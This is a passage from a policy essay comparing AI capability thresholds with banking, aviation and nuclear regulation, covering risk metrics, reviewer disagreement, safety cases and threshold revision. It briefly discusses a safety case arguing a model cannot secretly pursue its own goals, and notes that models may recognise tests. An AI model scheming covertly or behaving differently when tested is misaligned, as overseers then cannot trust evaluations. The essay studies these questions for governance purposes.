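*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) tries to apply the banking rules to AI developers. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, often before anyone outside has access. Testers would report dangerous findings to a government office, which would pass them to expert groups and watch for the same problem at more than one company, such as a way around safeguards that works at two developers.

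The proposal also has three metrics, which determine how strictly a developer must control a model:

- **Effective Compute-at-Risk** is training computation multiplied by a score for the model's autonomy and another for its reach. Both scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry.
- **Cumulative Red-Team Hours** counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent testers and those with deeper access.
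- **Alignment Robustness Score** measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack or in unfamiliar situations.

In Mehta's worked example, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10^25. Because the developer has disclosed only part of the necessary information, the regulator instead uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25, which gives 6.4 × 10^25. This is above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest tier. That tier requires 1,000 weighted hours of testing and a robustness score of at least 0.75. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the model, but these count as only 588 after weighting, and its robustness score is 0.62. The developer must therefore isolate the model further, stop expanding its use and pay for an independent evaluation.

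Penalizing a developer for secrecy is a clever idea, but the weights given to testing hours matter as much here as weights do in banking. The company's own testers supplied 1,200 of the hours, at a weight of 0.3. If that weight were 0.65, the total would be 1,008 and the model would pass.

Another problem is that a model's autonomy score can fall even when the model hasn't changed. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous, this model's score halves and its compute-at-risk falls to 3.2 × 10^25, below the strictest tier. American supervisors made a similar mistake when they compared banks with peers whose capital was also shrinking. A regulator could avoid this mistake by lowering the tiers as the industry advances.

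Mehta matches six parts of the Basel system with AI versions:

| Basel mechanism | AI version | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Capital based on risk | Stronger controls for riskier or less tested models | No full equivalent |
| Extra rules for the largest global banks | Strictest rules for developers whose failure would affect the whole sector | The EU's systemic-risk category is closest |
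| Countercyclical buffer | Controls that tighten when abilities surge, under guided discretion | Nothing |
| Public disclosure | Published computing use, safety results and incident counts | Some EU duties and voluntary reports |
| Plans for closing a failed bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model | Anthropic's earlier promises to pause |
| Central banks' technical staff | A government unit with AI experts | The UK AI Security Institute and similar bodies |

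Mehta admits that the system could fail in seven ways. Companies could capture the regulator, or a government could abuse its access to coerce them. Compliance costs could favour large developers, and countries that stay out could become havens. Strict rules could slow useful research or drive it underground, and developers might race to cross a milestone before tougher controls take effect.

Mehta considers the seventh, gaming the metrics, the most important. Under the proposed remedy, which borrows from the output floor for banks, developers would publish a score from standard tables beside their own, and outside auditors could check both.

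Mehta also accepts that AI lacks some of what makes bank regulation work. Investors sell the shares of a bank that looks weak, but no market continuously prices the danger that a developer creates for everyone else. AI also has no equivalent of a lender of last resort to step in if a dangerous system spreads.

A critic could say that ratios and tiers would give false assurance under these conditions. Mehta replies that the metrics are a starting point, to be tested in simulated incidents. These simulations could show whether reports reach the right people quickly, but not whether 5 × 10^25 is a sensible place for the strictest tier. The reporting system is the stronger half of the proposal because it would be useful even if all the cut-offs were wrong.

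### Nuclear power and aviation

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute held a workshop on the role of thresholds in governing AI. Representatives of nuclear power and aviation met experts from AI developers and the EU's AI Office and discussed, among other topics, whether AI could use thresholds like those in nuclear power and aviation. Both industries directly state an acceptable probability of harm. For example, Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely.

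Some participants doubted that anyone could set such a figure for AI, because the systems are new, keep changing, have few past incidents to learn from and can do almost anything. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed its thresholds.

That reply shows that an industry can start before it has a long accident record, but aircraft engineers can also get evidence from testing parts. Confirming a rate of one failure in a billion hours by flight testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for one aircraft. But if two backup pumps each fail once in 1,000 uses, and they fail independently, engineers can calculate that both will fail together about once in a million. Researchers can't yet break an AI model into parts with known failure rates.

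Ideally, a threshold should state how much risk the public will accept, and aviation is still the better guide to that. Banking is more useful for understanding how companies behave once a threshold exists, because a bank, like an AI developer, can profit from taking risks while other people bear much of the loss.

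## Should a capability threshold be treated as data or as a decision?

Aviation regulators start with an acceptable chance of a crash and work back to how reliable each part has to be. If AI developers could do the same, they could calculate a capability threshold, and people could stop arguing about its wording.

### Deriving the line from a level of risk

Koessler and colleagues describe how to calculate a capability threshold. Somebody first sets a risk threshold, which is the highest acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given size. Researchers then build a risk model, which traces the ways an AI ability could lead to that harm. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the estimated risk exceeds the risk threshold.

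In a hypothetical example, a regulator will accept an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year of a successful biological attack. Analysts believe that 50 people try each year, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. If an AI model raised that chance to three in a million, the added risk would reach the regulator's limit, since 50 times two in a million is 1 in 10,000. The capability threshold is therefore a tripling of an attacker's chance of success.

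This approach has three advantages. Testers can compare their results with a multiple like this, as Anthropic did with its ratios of 2.8 and 5. The same limit can apply to biology and to cyberattacks, so a company doesn't guard closely against one danger while accepting ten times the risk from the other. And because the limit comes before the tests, nobody can decide after seeing a result that the risk was acceptable all along.

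But if the regulator will accept only 1 in 100,000, the threshold becomes a 20 percent improvement in an attacker's chances, although the evidence is the same. Other industries can't supply the right figure either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

Some regulators also treat one large accident as worse than many small ones. The Dutch nuclear limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance per year for an accident that kills 10 people, but 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. The Dutch therefore accept 100 times fewer expected deaths (deaths multiplied by probability) from the larger accident. This choice is defensible, but accident statistics could not show that it is correct.

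The estimates are also weak. If 500 people try each year instead of 50, the threshold in the example again falls from a tripling to a 20 percent increase. So a tenfold error in one estimate moves the threshold as far as a tenfold change in the risk that society accepts.

Errors that large are realistic. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted attacks. Each calculates risk by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage they do. For ransomware attacks on smaller firms, nine security experts estimated how these factors would change as AI solved harder test problems. Murray and colleagues also asked a language model to make the estimates while playing five different experts. Its probabilities were close to those of the human experts,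 but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. The resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

Cybercrime should be one of the easier cases, because there are many past attacks to study. For AI more broadly, *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that many potential harms have neither happened nor been meaningfully imagined, so analysts can't list all the events whose probabilities they need.

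A bad estimate can still be useful if other people can check it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the cyber study, gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If no rise appears, analysts know they need to review the model. A threshold defined as "meaningful help" is much harder to prove wrong. Developers could do much more of this work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's risk modelling at 9 percent and criticised it for not explicitly estimating the probability and size of harm.

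This is a good argument for estimating risk, but not for letting the estimates set the threshold. Koessler and colleagues also want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds without determining them. They warn that a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, as weak banks did when their own models helped set their risk weights.

Developers often assess how much risk a model adds, which requires choosing a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that total risk can climb unnoticed if that baseline keeps moving. If each new model is allowed to add up to 10 percent to the risk from the best existing one, ten models can raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level without any of them exceeding the limit. American bank supervisors made the mistake of using a moving baseline when they compared banks with their peers.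 OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this in some thresholds by comparing with the tools of 2021 or the models of 2023, although testers can no longer observe the world as it was then.

### Two reviewers with the same evidence

Suppose a company asks two outside reviewers whether its new model has reached a biological weapons threshold. If it has, the company must delay the release for three months to add safeguards. Both reviewers study the same tests and estimate a 10 percent chance that the model has the dangerous ability.

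One reviewer thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be 50 times as bad as needlessly delaying a harmless one. The other worries more about the medical research that a delay would hold up, and thinks it would be only 4 times as bad. By the same reasoning as the cut-off formula, the first wants a delay whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 51, or about 2 percent, and the second only when it is above 1 in 5, or 20 percent. If both put the chance between those two figures, the first reports that the model has reached the threshold and the second reports that it hasn't. Neither has made a mistake, but someone who reads only their conclusions may think they disagree about biology, when they actually disagree about how bad each kind of error would be.

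More evidence might settle the matter, depending on how good it is. The table shows what one further test would do to their shared estimate of 10 percent:

| Test | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Chance of danger if no alarm | Chance of danger if alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 10% | 1.2% | 50% |
| Poor | 50% | 30% | 7% | 16% |

The reviewers agree after the good test, whatever the result, because both consider 1.2 percent low enough and 50 percent too high, but they still disagree after the poor test. People who want to treat thresholds as data are right that good measurement can make differences in values unimportant. But a test that a model may recognise, or a survey of 16 employees, is closer to the poor test.

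### Who should choose, and can they change their minds?

When the evidence can't settle the question, somebody has to choose which error to risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally make that choice, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. Google DeepMind has written that society, not the company, should decide which harms count as severe. Legislators have started to do this in California, where SB 53 defines catastrophic risk for legal purposes. Anthropic, however, uses the term in its ordinary sense in its policy and addresses the legal definition in separate documents.

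People who set a threshold can change it when it becomes inconvenient. The savings and loan regulator cut its capital minimum twice as the lenders it supervised weakened, and Anthropic narrowed a security requirement eight days before activating the protections that the requirement applied to. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, that the old policy had easily given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". But Anthropic had always been able to revise that policy.

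Calling the threshold data wouldn't do much to prevent it from being loosened, because anyone who wants a looser line can say that the measurements have improved. That may even be the easier way to loosen it. The Basel Committee kept its 8 percent total but loosened the definition of capital, which sounded technical. Anthropic likewise described its April 2026 changes to the research threshold as mostly clarifications. People are more likely to examine a change if its author has to defend it as a choice.

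Loosening a threshold just as a model approaches it is suspicious, especially if the developer's reason was already available when it wrote the threshold. Anthropic's narrowing of its security requirement fits that description. But in July 2026, as the company was getting close to its research threshold, it also ruled out one way of meeting it, and four months later it declared the threshold met anyway. Suspicious timing doesn't prove bad faith, but it is a reason to read the developer's explanation carefully.

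### A line that everyone can see

An arbitrary line can be worth keeping because everyone knows where it is. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person picks noon because they expect the other to, even though one o'clock would be just as good. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. He thought this explained why enemies in a war can keep to "no gas" more easily than to "some gas", which leaves them arguing about how much and where.

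In a 1928 dissent about a Kentucky tax that exempted mortgages due within five years, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that any exact line looks arbitrary on its own. But if a line is necessary and logic can't determine where it goes, he wrote, judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) defends AI thresholds in much the same way, by comparing them with a speed limit of 65 miles per hour instead of 66.

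The 8 percent capital ratio worked partly as a focal point, since anyone who wanted a lower number had to ask for it openly. But a focal point is useful only if people can see who has crossed it. An inspector can count training computation or the days in a waiting period. If the threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, though, even the company can't tell a speedup of 1.97 times from one of 2. The focal point argument therefore supports compute thresholds much better than most capability thresholds.

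Holmes's exception also gives a reason to move a line eventually. Europe's compute threshold was just below the compute used to train the largest models of 2023, but at the pace described earlier, the largest training run now uses about 260 times the threshold. If the purpose is to single out the most advanced models, the threshold is now very wide of the mark.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that a precise rule, such as a speed limit, costs more to write than a standard, such as "drive safely", because somebody has to work out its content in advance, but costs less each time somebody applies it. If a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case to apply, while a standard costs 10 to write and 10 per case, the rule is cheaper overall once there are more than ten cases.

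Thousands of banks report their capital every quarter, so a rule suits them. By contrast, only about a dozen companies have frontier safety policies, hard determinations are fairly rare, and a detailed rule would soon need rewriting. This favours a rule for the first filter, which applies to every large training run, and a standard for the final judgment. Schuett and colleagues add that specific rules are easier to enforce but can encourage a box-ticking attitude. The weakness of a standard is that much depends on who applies it.

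### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's current policy mostly replaces fixed requirements with arguments of this kind. It keeps capability thresholds, but at each one it mainly recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" about the remaining risk. Anthropic found specific lists of future controls "overly rigid".

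A safety case is attractive because it can consider a model together with its safeguards and users. A fixed threshold treats two equally capable models alike, even if one has good filters and the other has none. But a safety case still needs cut-offs, because somebody has to decide what counts as "strong" and how much extra risk is "significant". Each reader now sets those cut-offs for themselves, and Anthropic concedes that one party's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

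Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much depends on who is judging. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because that would require both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its situation, and tests suggested that it lacked at least one. Six outsiders spent about four person-months reviewing the case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

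They found that the case never defined "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also challenged the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

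CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own minimum for severe harm. Another judge could reasonably accept one example and reject the other. The review was still useful because it showed that an important premise rested on little more than an analogy with human employees.

When developers write safety cases for their own models, they may also pick tests that are unlikely to reveal the ability they are trying to rule out, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns. It seems safer to keep a fixed threshold that determines when a developer must present a safety case and who must review it, and to use the case to decide which safeguards are enough.

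### Design choices and their costs

The two reviewers could have avoided confusion by reporting their 10 percent estimate separately from their verdicts. IMF staff did something like this when they built their "better ruler" for reserves and treated the amount a country needs as a separate question. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a similar split for AI. A public authority would set the acceptable failure rate and define the operating conditions, and engineers would then test whether the system meets that standard. Their example is an automatic braking system. The method suits brakes better than weapons because it samples random disturbances and leaves out deliberate attacks. Separation is also politically difficult, since the authority has to publicly defend a failure rate that allows some harm.

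Publishing a range takes little effort and is usually more honest. The IMF asks for reserves of 100 to 150 percent of its measure, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 was more informative than Anthropic's statement that its speed-up was less than 2. But a range doesn't determine what to do. Anthropic had met that part of its threshold by October 2026 if only the top of the interval has to pass 2, but not if the bottom does too. Somebody has to decide in advance which end counts, or the company can pick the one it prefers.

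American bank supervisors sort banks by several capital ratios, and a bank has to pass all of them to count as adequately capitalised. AI developers could combine tests too, but the result depends heavily on how they do it. Suppose each of three independent tests flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones:

| When the developer acts | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
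|---|---|---|
| One test alone raises an alarm | 80% | 10% |
| Any of the three does | 99% | 27% |
| At least two do | 90% | 3% |
| All three do | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two alarms works better than a single test on both counts. That advantage shrinks or disappears if the tests fail together, for example because the model recognises all of them, so a developer needs different kinds of evidence, not just more benchmarks. Gathering that evidence takes time and money. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* recommends testing only models above a compute threshold, because testing every new model would burden start-ups.

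Fixing the response in advance makes it harder for officials to put off acting, which was the point of prompt corrective action for banks. Anthropic had a similar rule in its May 2025 policy, under which it could deploy a model only if the model was well short of the threshold or the required safeguards were in place. The drawback, which GovAI identified, is that an expensive response gives a company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. A sensible compromise is to fix the early steps that take little effort, such as notifying a regulator and bringing in outside reviewers, and leave more of the later response to judgment. However, this makes it less certain what the company will do when the danger is greatest.

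Responses can also grow in steps. The countercyclical buffer rises gradually, so a small error in the credit gap changes a bank's requirement only slightly. A developer could require closer monitoring when progress reaches 1.5 times the normal rate, an outside review at 1.75 and the full set of measures at 2. It would then matter much less whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible. However, more steps mean more thresholds to dispute and more companies close to one of them. Some decisions, such as publishing model weights, can't be made in steps because they can't be reversed.

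Having an outsider make the determination would address the conflict of interest most directly. Anthropic thinks third parties should probably decide which safety arguments are adequate across the industry, but under its own policy outside reviewers only comment. The policy requires an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic's determination in November relied on future models, so it is unclear whether any current model has crossed that threshold.

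Financial history gives reason not to expect too much from outside judges. The savings and loan regulator was separate from the lenders it supervised and still let insolvent ones grow. An outside judge needs the power to act and no stake in the industry looking healthy. Good reviews also take a lot of work. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, so a review as thorough as the one of Google DeepMind's safety case would need about four people working full-time. Reviewers would also have to see commercial and security secrets, which makes a leak more likely.

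Every threshold needs a review schedule. The IMF published its reserve weights in 2011, and after looking at new evidence in 2013, it proposed raising one of them and explained why. Arnold and Bernardo recommend that AI laws name a competent body to make updates and include a purpose clause, which states what the threshold is for and limits how far an update can go. Such a clause could have settled whether Europe's compute threshold should rise with the largest models or fall as training becomes more efficient. The five-year adjustments that the Federal Reserve is considering for banks would be far too slow for AI, because training runs would grow about 1,000-fold between reviews, compared with fourfold if reviews were yearly.

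Frequent reviews give companies more chances to lobby for looser thresholds, and Congress's 2018 update went well beyond adjusting for inflation. One protection is to let stricter thresholds take effect immediately but delay looser ones until six months after the reasons for them are published. The drawback is that a developer with good reason to think a threshold is too strict would still have to follow it for those six months.
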